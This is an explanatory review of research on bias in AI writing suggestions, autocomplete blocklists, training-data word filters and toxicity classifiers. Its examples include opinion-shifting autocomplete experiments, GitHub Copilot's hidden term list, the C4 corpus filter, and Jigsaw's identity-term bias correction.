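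Several of the same researchers addressed both problems in a larger project with 2,582 participants, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). They preregistered its two experiments, recording their plans in advance. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, and some read a fixed list of the assistant's arguments before writing alone. In the second, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked these participants for their opinions weeks earlier.

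In the first experiment, people who used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone, on a scale from 1 ("no") through 3 ("not sure") to 5 ("yes"). In the second experiment, people who used the assistant moved towards its position from their earlier answers, while the control group's answers stayed the same.

The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who accepted no suggested words. These participants probably disagreed with the suggestions most, which makes the shift more striking. But participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so this comparison is not randomized.

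Suggestions during writing had a stronger effect than the fixed list of arguments. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, also concludes that the extra information in the suggestions doesn't fully explain the effect. The researchers attribute part of it to people writing the biased views themselves. Psychologists have proposed that people in this situation may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or have one side's arguments fresher in their memory. The experiments weren't designed to tell these explanations apart, but fresher memory could also explain the shift in people who accepted no suggestions.

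Few participants noticed the bias. About three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the 2023 experiment, even among people whose view the assistant opposed, only 30% noticed that it was one-sided.

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. This suggests that the small print under many AI products, which asks users to check for mistakes, may not protect them from biased suggestions. The team wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared alongside each suggestion.

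Changing when and where suggestions appear may be more promising. Bhat and colleagues propose that software show text at the cursor only when the writer's direction is already clear, and put any suggestion that could change the topic or argument in a sidebar. Nobody has yet shown that this prevents the shift, but it targets the moment when their interviewees lost their train of thought.

### Why an unbiased model need not produce unbiased writing

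Opinions on fracking may be easier to change than assumptions about what a detective looks like. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2026) tested such assumptions with 414 people, who each continued seven short stories on a simulated phone keyboard. The keyboard offered 340 of them up to three suggested words at a time and the other 74 none. For each story, the researchers instructed the model to follow or contradict a stereotype about gender or sexuality, for example by suggesting words that made the president a man or a woman.

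In five versions of the stories, writers could choose a character's gender. The table shows how many stereotyped characters they wrote for each counter-stereotyped one.

| Character (stereotyped choice) | No suggestions | Stereotyped suggestions | Counter-stereotyped suggestions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detective's partner (man) | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President (man) | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor (man) | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
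| Person marrying Joe (woman) | 12.0 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| Person marrying Sherry (man) | 5.7 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

Counter-stereotyped suggestions made a statistically significant difference in every case except Joe's wedding, but they never made the stereotyped choice the less common one. Stereotyped suggestions made no significant difference, mostly because people already made stereotyped choices without help. However, the unaided group had only 74 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase, and a handful of stories would greatly change some of these ratios.

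The writer is the reason why removing bias from the model doesn't remove it from the text. People were more likely to reject a suggested word if it would have made the detective or the president a woman. Even a keyboard that suggested men and women equally often would therefore leave more men in the stories. The detective figures show by how much. Among stories that specified the partner's gender, about 9% had a woman when the keyboard always suggested a man, and about 42% when it always suggested a woman. If the effect grows in a straight line between these two points, as Baumler and Daumé assume, then

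share of women written ≈ 9% + 0.33 × share of women suggested

If a keyboard suggested a woman half the time, about 26% of the detectives in the stories would be women. In 2023, 26.3% of American detectives were women, but a keyboard that suggested a woman at that rate would produce only 17.7% in the stories. To match the real-world figure, it would have to suggest a woman 52.2% of the time. Baumler and Daumé don't say which share would be fair, and people who want parity would configure the keyboard differently from those who want the real-world figure. But parity is out of reach here, since even a keyboard that always suggested a woman produced only about 42%.

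Writers could also accept one part of a suggestion but not another. When the model suggested a threatening woman as president, people more often made the president a woman, but they wrote her as benevolent.

These results suggest that Gmail's ban on gendered pronouns may not have changed much, since it left writers to their own assumptions, as in the "no suggestions" column. Offering both pronouns, as the Android keyboard did, may not change much either. Baumler and Daumé suspect that a counter-stereotyped word would have even less influence beside the stereotyped one, although they didn't test this. The problem is probably smaller in email than in stories, because someone writing about a real investor usually knows the person's gender, while someone inventing a detective has to pick one.

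### Whose style moves

All the models so far, apart from the caption keyboard, were instructed to take a side. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) gave their model no instruction to favour any culture. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email a boss asking for two weeks' leave. Some participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's first suggestion for food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas.

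The researchers say that Americans gained more from the suggestions, but this depends on how one measures the gain. Indians finished 35% faster with suggestions and Americans 30% faster, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The American advantage appears only when the researchers divide writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted. Indians accepted more suggestions for a similar result, and accepted text made up 53% of their essays, compared with 42% for Americans. This could mean that the suggestions suited them less well, but someone who accepts many suggestions will also tend to gain less from each additional one. The researchers tried to allow for this by leaving out essays with more than seven accepted suggestions, which only partly solves the problem.

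Indians also changed at least one suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. The paper treats this gap as highly significant, but its test repeatedly resampled the same 65 people who had suggestions, which makes a small difference look more certain than it is. The experiment supports the claim that Indians had to accept more text to save a similar amount of time, but it doesn't show that Americans saved more time overall.

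The evidence on style is somewhat better. The researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. The researchers then compared essays that one group wrote with suggestions to essays that the other group wrote unaided. Suggestions made Indian essays more similar to unaided American essays (d = 0.22) and had a smaller effect in the other direction (d = 0.12). A classifier also guessed the writer's country from a leave request, which contains no festivals or film stars to reveal it. It was right for 82.9% of requests written without suggestions and 60% of those written with them.

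Better grammar doesn't explain the convergence, as suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups. The Indian essays contained a higher share of accepted text, which may explain some of it. Both groups may also have been moving towards GPT-4o's style, which is closer to American writing. Indian writers lose something distinctive either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Training on more Indian text would help if the model lacks Indian material, but would help less if any single model makes its users sound alike.

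Essays written with suggestions can lose cultural detail. One person writing about Diwali without suggestions mentioned the worship of the goddess Laxmi, while another who had suggestions wrote of family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth", which could describe almost any holiday. It is less certain that suggestions changed what people said they liked. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions named sushi as their favourite food and none of the 24 without did, but chance could easily produce such a difference.

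### From the experiment to the inbox

The opinion experiments used much stronger bias than an ordinary product is likely to have. In the 2023 study, 86% of the complete sentences that the assistant suggested supported the side the researchers had chosen. In early trials, when a writer argued firmly for the opposite view, GPT-3's suggestions began to support that view too, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. A normal predictor has no such instruction, so its suggestions will tend to match the writer's view, especially if it learns from past mail. This should weaken its influence on people who already hold firm views more than on people who start with "I'm not sure whether".

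The length of a suggestion also matters. Smart Compose usually offers a few words, which leave less room for an argument than the 24-word suggestions in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' first experiment. Tools that draft whole emails leave far more room, but the writer reads the draft all at once instead of seeing suggestions while writing, so the results may not apply to these tools, and the effect could be stronger or weaker.

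All these researchers except Arnold and colleagues report recruiting participants online, some through the website Prolific, and most participants wrote for strangers about assigned subjects. A person writing to her own boss has more reason to check each word. The surveys also took place soon after the writing, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the change of opinion in their study was probably temporary and no larger than the effect of ordinary advertising. But participants used the assistant only once, while people use email every day, and nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades with repeated exposure. Naaman told Science News that swaying 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an election. His arithmetic may be right, but the experiments measured answers on a five-point scale and didn't test whether people changed their votes.

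In everyday use, suggestions are more likely to change what people write than what they believe. Arnold and colleagues found that an ordinary predictor made people's wording more predictable, and Agarwal and colleagues found that writing lost cultural detail with a model that had not been told to remove it. A lasting change in someone's politics would require a consistently one-sided assistant and an effect that persists for more than a few hours. To test for such a change, an email provider could randomly switch suggestions off for some consenting users for several months and survey everyone at the start, at the end and some time later.

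Filters are poorly suited to this kind of bias. One suggestion in the 2026 experiments was that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment, which bars cruel and unusual punishment. The sentence is polite and states a position that many people hold, so an insult classifier would not block it. The bias is that every suggestion takes the same side, which a filter can't detect by checking one suggestion at a time. It could only block all suggestions on the subject, including useful ones.

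## Blocklists in products and in training data

A blocklist uses even less context than a filter that checks one whole suggestion at a time, because it checks only for listed words. Providers still use blocklists in code editors, word processors and search boxes. Engineers also use them to choose web pages for training language models, and a single listed word can exclude a whole page.

### How matching works, and why providers keep using it

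Blocklist software usually converts text to a standard form, such as all lower case, and then searches it for listed entries. It can match any run of letters, in which case an entry for "sex" also blocks "Essex", or only whole words, in which case "sexx" gets through.

Neither rule depends on meaning. *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation* (Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "scum", which is an insult after someone's name but harmless in "what is pond scum". A blocklist that contains "scum" blocks both. Engineers can adjust a classifier's cut-off, but with a blocklist they can only delete the entry, which allows both uses, or replace it with a longer phrase.

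Lists also miss a great deal. "Girls are bad at math" contains no word that anyone would ban, and people can evade a list by respelling the words on it. Hazen and colleagues found "eediot" in Bing's search logs. PC Gamer's *Microsoft banned the word Microslop in its Copilot Discord server* reports that after Microsoft blocked that nickname, users got through for a while with "Microsl0p", spelled with a zero.

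Providers accept these errors for practical reasons. Looking up a word takes far less than a millisecond, which suits a feature like Smart Compose that has to respond within 60 milliseconds. A moderator can add an offensive suggestion to the list as soon as someone reports it, and the entry will keep blocking that suggestion even if a retrained classifier might let it through. Engineers can also explain a block by pointing to the entry that caused it, although search companies mostly keep their methods secret so that people can't work around them.

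The main drawback of blocklists is the work of maintaining them. *Learning to classify inappropriate query-completions* (Gupta and Santos, 2017) describes a commercial search engine whose lists held tens of thousands of terms and blocked a few million queries. Staff had built the lists over several years from user reports and by paying people to search for missed cases, yet the lists caught only about half of the inappropriate queries in the paper's test. A provider that adds a language has to repeat much of that work.

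### The hidden list in GitHub Copilot

In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that Copilot, the code-completion tool from Microsoft's GitHub, came with an encoded list of 1,170 terms. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list served as both a pre-filter on what the programmer had typed and a post-filter on what the model proposed.

GitHub had stored the terms as hashes. A hash function always turns the same word into the same number, but nobody can simply run it backwards to get the word. Copilot could therefore compare hashes without containing a readable list of slurs. The protection is weak for ordinary words, because anyone can hash a dictionary and look for matches.

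The blocklist included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist" as well as slurs. These words are sensitive but are not insults, and they appear in ordinary programs, for example in a menu of countries. Dolan-Gavitt called the approach "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were meant more to save the company embarrassment than to protect users.

Programmers later complained that Copilot stopped completing their code when it contained "gender" or "sex". In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a thread on GitHub's community forum, one user called the behaviour "unexpected and undocumented" and reported it as a bug. Another worked in fashion, where age and gender are basic categories in the data. Someone suggested disguising the word by putting "x_" in front of it. Elsewhere, programmers reported the same problem with school records and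 with the prefix "trans_", which they had used to abbreviate "transaction". Someone writing a program to detect slurs said Copilot wouldn't help until the list of slurs was out of the file.

These reports don't show how often completion fails, and some of the failures may have had other causes. One programmer had no trouble analysing census data, and another found that Copilot's chat feature handled gender while its autocomplete did not. Still, the pattern fits a pre-filter, because the trigger was a word the programmer had already typed. With such a filter, as in Outlook, a single listed word can stop suggestions for most of a file.

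It is unclear whether GitHub still uses the 2021 list. GitHub doesn't appear to have published the terms it currently blocks or explained why "gender" would be one of them. A user complained on GitHub's *Copilot Discussions* board that a "Responsible AI Service" had marked an ordinary response as "filtered", so the user could see that a filter had acted.

Microsoft applied a list more narrowly in Word. Microsoft's *New AI tools help writers be more clear, concise and inclusive* describes a feature that suggests rewrites of whole sentences and hides any that contain words the company's researchers consider more likely to offend. As described, the list restricts only what Word suggests. But a rewrite normally keeps most of the writer's words, so a historian who quotes a listed slur would probably get no help with that sentence's grammar. A separate feature, which users have to turn on, suggests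 replacements such as "firefighter" for "fireman". Microsoft consults native speakers about which of these suggestions would be unwelcome in their countries.

### Rules for combinations of words

Search engines can avoid some errors by blocking combinations of words. Gupta and Santos describe a rule that blocks "X are Y" when X is on a list of groups, such as Christians or Muslims, and Y is on a list of insults, such as "idiots", but allows either word without the other. The search engine had similar pairs for violence, so it blocked "beheading" with "video" but would allow a query about the beheading of Anne Boleyn.

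Such rules need few entries, since a list of 200 groups and a list of 500 insults cover 100,000 combinations. But somebody still has to add every plural and synonym, and the rules work on words alone. They would block "why do people say Christians are idiots", which might come from a Christian looking for an answer. Hazen and colleagues mention "prince william trash", which looks like an insult to the prince but probably refers to rubbish collection in Prince William County, Virginia. Checking queries against a database of places, books and songs can prevent some of these mistakes.

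Under a stricter rule, the search engine shows no suggestions for an opening if several of the top candidates are offensive, because its filter may have missed equally offensive ones further down. Hazen and colleagues found that neither Google nor Bing offered any suggestions after "jews are", "muslims are" or "catholics are". This rule prevents another slur from replacing a blocked one, but it also withholds every harmless question that begins the same way.

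Removing only the insults can cause a different distortion. In an example from Hazen and colleagues, the unfiltered predictions for a divisive public figure include "is a liar", "is evil" and "is a moron". Without those, the list is mostly "is right", "is awesome" and "is great". Each block is defensible, but together they leave a list that looks like campaign material. Hazen and colleagues suggest removing praise too and keeping only neutral queries.

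### What Google removes from search predictions

Google broadened its written rules on autocomplete predictions in 2018. Its rule on hateful predictions had covered race, ethnic origin, religion, disability, gender, age, nationality, veteran status, sexual orientation and gender identity. Google extended it to any prediction that people could reasonably see as hateful or prejudiced toward any group or individual. It also began to remove predictions that glorify or trivialise violence or disparage victims. Google allowed exceptions for a compelling public interest, and for a song or book title if the prediction also contained a word such as "lyrics" or "book". Search Engine Land's *Google expanding types of predictions they remove from autocomplete* reports that the change followed years of controversy and lawsuits, during which Google had maintained that predictions simply reflected what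 people searched for.

The Verge's *Google search autocomplete suggestion policy change 2020 election* reported that Google added a rule on elections to its autocomplete policy before the 2020 American presidential vote. Google's current policy also covers claims about how to vote or whether an election was fair, hazardous health claims, disparaging terms attached to a named person, and poorly supported accusations of serious crimes. It allows exceptions for educational, historical, artistic and scientific material. In a post on how predictions work, Google acknowledges that its caution about names blocks some predictions that break no rule, and argues that this is acceptable because people can still type the search themselves.

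Outsiders have to infer from the predictions how Google applies these rules. Leidinger and Rogers, of the University of Amsterdam, compared predictions from Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo in *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?* (2023). They typed "why are", the name of a group and "so", and recorded what each search engine added. Google and DuckDuckGo removed most stereotypes about sexual orientations, religions, political groups and nationalities, but far fewer about age and gender. Yahoo removed little. Leidinger's slides on the study show Yahoo completing the question about Jews with "cheap" and "rich". Other completions described women as "sensitive" and "controlling", and men as "shallow" and "self-absorbed".

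Google did not always give the most protection to the groups with the least power. Leidinger told Hendrix and Rand (2023), in *Choosing Our Words Carefully*, that Google's only completion for Americans was "friendly", that its completions for Germans were "tall" and "smart", and that it gave none for Italians or British people. She didn't argue that this was necessarily wrong, but she questioned why women had less protection than Italians.

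Google's written policy doesn't explain why it treats predictions about gender and age differently from those about nationality, because the policy named all three even before 2018. The difference must lie in how Google applies the policy. One likely reason is that "controlling" is too mild for most lists of insults, so a rule against combinations of groups and insults would miss it. Blocking every prediction after the opening words, as Google apparently did for Italians, would catch it but would also block the many ordinary questions that people ask about women.

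However, an empty list of predictions doesn't prove that a filter acted. 9to5Google quotes Google's explanation that a prediction may be missing because its systems detected a possible violation, because someone reported it, or because few people search for it. Low search volume could explain missing predictions for small groups, but it can't easily explain why there were predictions about Germans and none about the British.

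Two other studies found a similar order of priorities. *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (2021) collected about 2,000 stereotypes about 274 groups from the same three search engines. Most of the offensive ones came from Yahoo, Google had turned off completion for often-targeted groups, and none of the three produced stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people. Rogers (2023), in *Algorithmic probing*, found that Google heavily moderated religion, ethnicity and sexuality, but not ageism or stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. It also moderated English more than southern European and Balkan languages. This difference is consistent with rules that need separate upkeep in each language, but Google may also have chosen to put fewer staff on those languages.

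Leidinger and Rogers gave chat models similar prompts in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* The categories the models handled poorly included ethnic groups and sexual orientation, which search engines had covered best. Instructing the models to be safe improved the results but didn't remove the problem.

### How a word list shaped a training corpus

One of the best-known blocklists began in an autocomplete feature. The stock-photo company Shutterstock published the words it kept out of its search suggestions as *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*. The company chose the words by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", and warned that the answer was subjective and varied between cultures.

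Google researchers later used the list to filter C4, a collection of English web pages for training language models. They removed every page that contained a listed word. A photo site shouldn't suggest the word "sex", but the word's presence is a poor reason to discard a page about sexual health. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without this step to find out what it had removed.

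The list reduced C4 from 395 million pages to 365 million, a loss of 8%. Measured in tokens (words and punctuation marks), C4 shrank from 198 billion to 156 billion, a loss of 21%. The pages that the list removed were therefore about 1,400 tokens long on average, compared with about 430 for those it kept. Long pages have more chances to contain a listed word, just as long emails did in Outlook. If one word in 5,000 were on the list and such words fell at random, the chance of losing a page of n words would be

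P(removed) = 1 − (4,999/5,000)ⁿ

or about 8% for 400 words and 24% for 1,400. Real pages don't scatter these words at random, but the rule is clearly harsher on a long article than on a short advertisement.

Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law and politics. The list evidently removed much more than pornography, though some of the remaining 69% may still be harmful, since a page about politics can be full of slurs.

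They also compared how often pages with various identity terms disappeared, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [ P(term and removed) / (P(term) × P(removed)) ]

A PMI of zero means that the list removes pages with the term as often as pages in general. If it removes 8% of all pages but 16% of pages that mention a term, the fraction is 2 and the PMI is log 2. Words for sexual orientations, including "heterosexual", scored higher than words for racial and ethnic groups. When the researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or not sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or relationships. Most of the removals in this small sample were therefore what the list's users wanted, but a substantial minority were ordinary pages.

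To identify dialect, Dodge and colleagues used a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and American census data. It estimates whether a text resembles African American English, Hispanic-aligned English or White-aligned English, or belongs in a catch-all category.

| Likeliest dialect of the page | Removed by the list | Share of the finished corpus |
|---|---:|---:|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
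| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The gap is large, but the dialect model probably exaggerates it. The blocklist includes a reclaimed slur that some Black Americans use among themselves. The model is more likely to classify a page containing that word as African American English, and the blocklist always removes the page, so classification and removal aren't independent. The model was also trained on tweets, which are usually shorter and less formal than web pages.

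The figures also imply that African American English would have been scarce in C4 even without the blocklist. Restoring the missing 42% would raise its share of the corpus only from 0.07% to about 0.11%. Other steps in making C4 may have contributed to the scarcity, such as the requirement that a language detector assign each page at least a 99% probability of being in English.

Dodge and colleagues advised against using blocklists to build training sets. Some later projects filter by website instead of by the words on the page. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that uses a list of 4.6 million web domains and a score for suspicious words in the address. This filter doesn't penalize a medical article for mentioning sex unless the word is in its address, but it removes every page on a banned domain.

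*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) combines the two methods by blocking a whole site if too many of its pages contain banned expressions. The paper acknowledges that this excludes many harmless sites, but accepts the loss in order to reduce harmful output. Shutterstock's list is no longer maintained, but an unofficial successor, *LDNOOBW V2*, merges lists from around the web into more than 50,000 words in 75 languages. Its compilers still want native speakers to review the words.

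### Poorer predictions after detoxification

Removing text from training data matters to writers only if the resulting model predicts their words less well. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested whether making a model less toxic has a similar effect. The study applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One continued the model's training on comments that people had labelled harmless. Two steered its choice of words as it wrote. The last generated ten continuations and kept the one that a classifier rated least toxic, much as a post-filter would.

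The researchers measured prediction quality with perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probabilities to the words that people really wrote:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [log p(w₁) + … + log p(wₙ)] )

A model that gives every word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. One of the steering methods raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". A word with a probability of 0.4 would typically drop to about 0.19 in the first kind of tweet and 0.09 in the second.

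Even before detoxification, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. The ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers strengthened the other steering method. No provider would ship a model in that condition, so the figure is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its likely size in a product.

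Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare the detoxified models' continuations with the original model's, using 50 openings in each dialect and three workers per comparison. Detoxification reduced toxicity, but the continuations of African American English were less fluent, strayed further from the topic and matched the style less well than those of White-aligned English. The researchers traced this to the labelled comments used by all four methods, because African American English and identity terms appear too often in comments labelled "toxic".

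### From missing text back to missing text

These findings suggest a feedback loop. If a filter removes some of a group's writing from the training data, the next model learns less about how the group writes and gives its words lower probabilities. People in the group then see fewer suggestions, or suggestions in another dialect. If they accept those suggestions, or avoid words that stop the software from offering any, their new writing contains less of their own dialect, and engineers may train a later model on that writing.

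Dodge and colleagues showed directly that filters remove the text by comparing the same corpus with and without the list. They expected models trained on the filtered version to work poorly for minorities, but they didn't train any to check. Xu and colleagues came close to such a test when they trained GPT-2 further on harmless comments. However, they selected those comments using human labels, not a word list, and GPT-2 had already learned from a broad range of web text. A model that has forgotten a dialect may behave differently from one that has hardly ever seen it. Since Dodge and colleagues released both versions of C4, researchers can train otherwise identical models on the two and compare them on the paired tweets. The list alone may have only a modest effect, because neither version contains much of the dialect.

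Lower probabilities should lead to fewer suggestions in software with a trigger threshold. Smart Compose's confidence score is the same average of log probabilities that appears in the perplexity formula, but it is calculated for the model's top candidate rather than for the words the writer used. Someone writing "she be working" may therefore get "is" as a high-confidence suggestion instead of no suggestion.

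In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, suggestions made Indian essays more like American ones. This supports the idea that writers adapt, although the experiment used a general-purpose model and compared nationalities. Xu and colleagues argue that speakers of African American English may have to switch dialects to get useful results, but they didn't observe anyone doing so.

The hardest part to measure on the open web is how writing shaped by suggestions returns to training data, because nobody can tell which words were suggested. This would be easier to study in Gmail, where the personal model learns from the writer's own sent mail. Unless Google excludes accepted suggestions from that training, each time a writer accepts "is" in place of "be", her model becomes slightly more likely to suggest "is" again.

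## How a classifier learns to flag text

A sensitivity classifier learns from labelled examples which features of text to associate with sensitive content, whereas a blocklist contains only the words that somebody put on it. The classifier can therefore come to treat "gay", or a feature of African American English, as evidence that text is sensitive, although nobody decided to block it.

### From labels to a decision

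Engineers collect thousands of texts and have people label each one, for example as abusive or harmless. A simple classifier (a logistic regression) then gives every word a weight, which is positive if the word appears more often in abusive texts and negative if it appears more often in harmless ones. To score a new text, it adds up the weights and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

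score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ))

The w's are the weights of the words in the text, and b reflects how common abuse is in the training set. The software flags the text if the score reaches the cut-off.

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 training comments are abusive. A text with no informative words should score 0.10, which makes b about −2.20. Suppose also that 100 of the comments contain "gay" and that 70 of those are abusive. A model that relies on the word will give it a weight of about 3.04, which raises the score to 0.70. "I" and "am" are common throughout the comments and have weights near zero, so "I am gay" scores 0.70, and a filter with a cut-off of 0.5 flags it. The filter also flags "I love my gay brother", which scores 0.59 if "love" has a weight of −0.5.

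If the model can use only the word "gay" to judge the 100 comments that contain it, it makes the fewest mistakes by flagging them all. That produces 30 mistakes, while flagging none produces 70. A predictor that always offers the likelier pronoun turns a 70–30 split into 100–0 in the same way. The 30 mistakes are only 0.3% of the 10,000 comments, so they barely affect overall accuracy, but they include every harmless comment that contains "gay".

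A larger model can use word order to learn that "gay" is usually harmless after "I am". But it needs harmless examples, and engineers often collect training texts by looking for abuse. In everyday writing, abuse may account for far fewer than 70 in 100 comments containing "gay".

### What Google's researchers found and repaired

The best-known real case comes from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that Jigsaw trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

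The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a separate sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. Together these figures give the share of comments with "gay" that were toxic:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

The last column below applies the same formula to other terms. It is approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

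| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Implied share of its comments that are toxic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

To measure the effect on the classifier, the researchers wrote sentence templates such as "I am [identity]" and "I hate all [identity]" and filled them with a wide range of identity terms. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Since only the term changed within a template, any difference in the error rate had to come from the term. They summed these differences over all terms:

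false-positive difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the false-positive rate for the whole test, and FPRₜ is the rate for sentences with term t. A classifier with the same false-positive rate for every term would score zero.

The researchers corrected the imbalance by adding harmless passages from Wikipedia articles for the terms with the most skewed data. They added enough that toxic comments were no more common with the term than without it. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. In the invented example above, adding 600 harmless comments containing "gay" would reduce the abusive share from 70 in 100 to 70 in 700, or 10%. Jigsaw needed only 4,620 passages in total and didn't have to pay anyone to label them all, because 99.5% of the 1,000 it checked were harmless. As a control, the researchers trained another version with 4,620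 passages chosen at random.

| Measure | Original | Random passages added | Targeted passages added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False-positive difference | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| False-negative difference | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Adding the targeted passages reduced the false-positive difference by 29% with almost no loss in performance on ordinary comments. Adding random passages didn't help, so the improvement came from the identity terms, not the extra text.

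However, most of the difference remained. One reason may be that encyclopedia articles rarely contain sentences like "I am gay", so the classifier was still trained on few harmless examples of people describing themselves. The method also corrects only the terms that somebody thinks to check. Dixon and colleagues acknowledged that it works poorly for words such as "white" and "black", which have many other uses.

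They also pointed out that the effects of a biased score can depend on how a website uses it. If the site deletes high-scoring comments, people will find it harder to discuss being gay there. If moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments with "gay" may appear sooner than others. A text predictor is more like the first site, because nobody reviews the suggestions it withholds.

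### How dialect became a sign of offence

A classifier can also penalise a group's writing when the text doesn't name any group. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective scored the first sentence 95% for toxicity and the second 6%.

Researchers trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, and identified each tweet's dialect with the same model that Dodge and colleagues later used on web pages. One classifier wrongly flagged as offensive 46.3% of the harmless tweets in African American English and 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. The other wrongly flagged 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive.

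The problem was hard to see from overall accuracy. The first classifier matched the labels on 94.3% of tweets in African American English and 87.5% of those in White-aligned English. Crowdworkers had labelled 77% of that collection offensive, and an even higher share of the tweets in African American English, so a classifier could match most of the labels on those tweets by calling nearly all of them offensive.

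The dialect model may exaggerate this gap, as it probably did for web pages. Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. Tweets by Black authors were about 1.5 times as likely to be labeled "offensive" as tweets by white authors. This gap is smaller than the one between dialects, as one would expect, since many Black Americans write in African American English only some of the time or not at all.

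Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same pattern in more datasets. They trained a simple classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets, then applied it to tweets by people who mostly used language associated with Black or white Americans. In nine of 11 comparisons, the classifiers flagged the Black-aligned tweets more often. The largest gap was for offensive language, where one classifier flagged 17.3% of the Black-aligned tweets and 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets.

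Nobody had labelled these new tweets, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in how often each group wrote abusive tweets. To allow for this, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with a reclaimed slur, most gaps narrowed and a few reversed. One classifier labelled 57.8% of the Black-aligned tweets hate speech, compared with 64.5% of the White-aligned ones. But among tweets with a common sexist insult, another classifier flagged Black-aligned tweets as hate speech 2.7 times as often as White-aligned ones, a wider gap than without the word restriction. Particular words therefore explain much of the disparity but probably not all of it.

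Some of the bias comes from how researchers choose texts. One of the five collections began with a search for terms from Hatebase, a public list of hate-speech vocabulary. Some of those terms are common in African American English, so the search returned a disproportionate number of tweets in that dialect. Labeling also adds bias, because crowdworkers usually see a sentence without knowing who wrote it or to whom.

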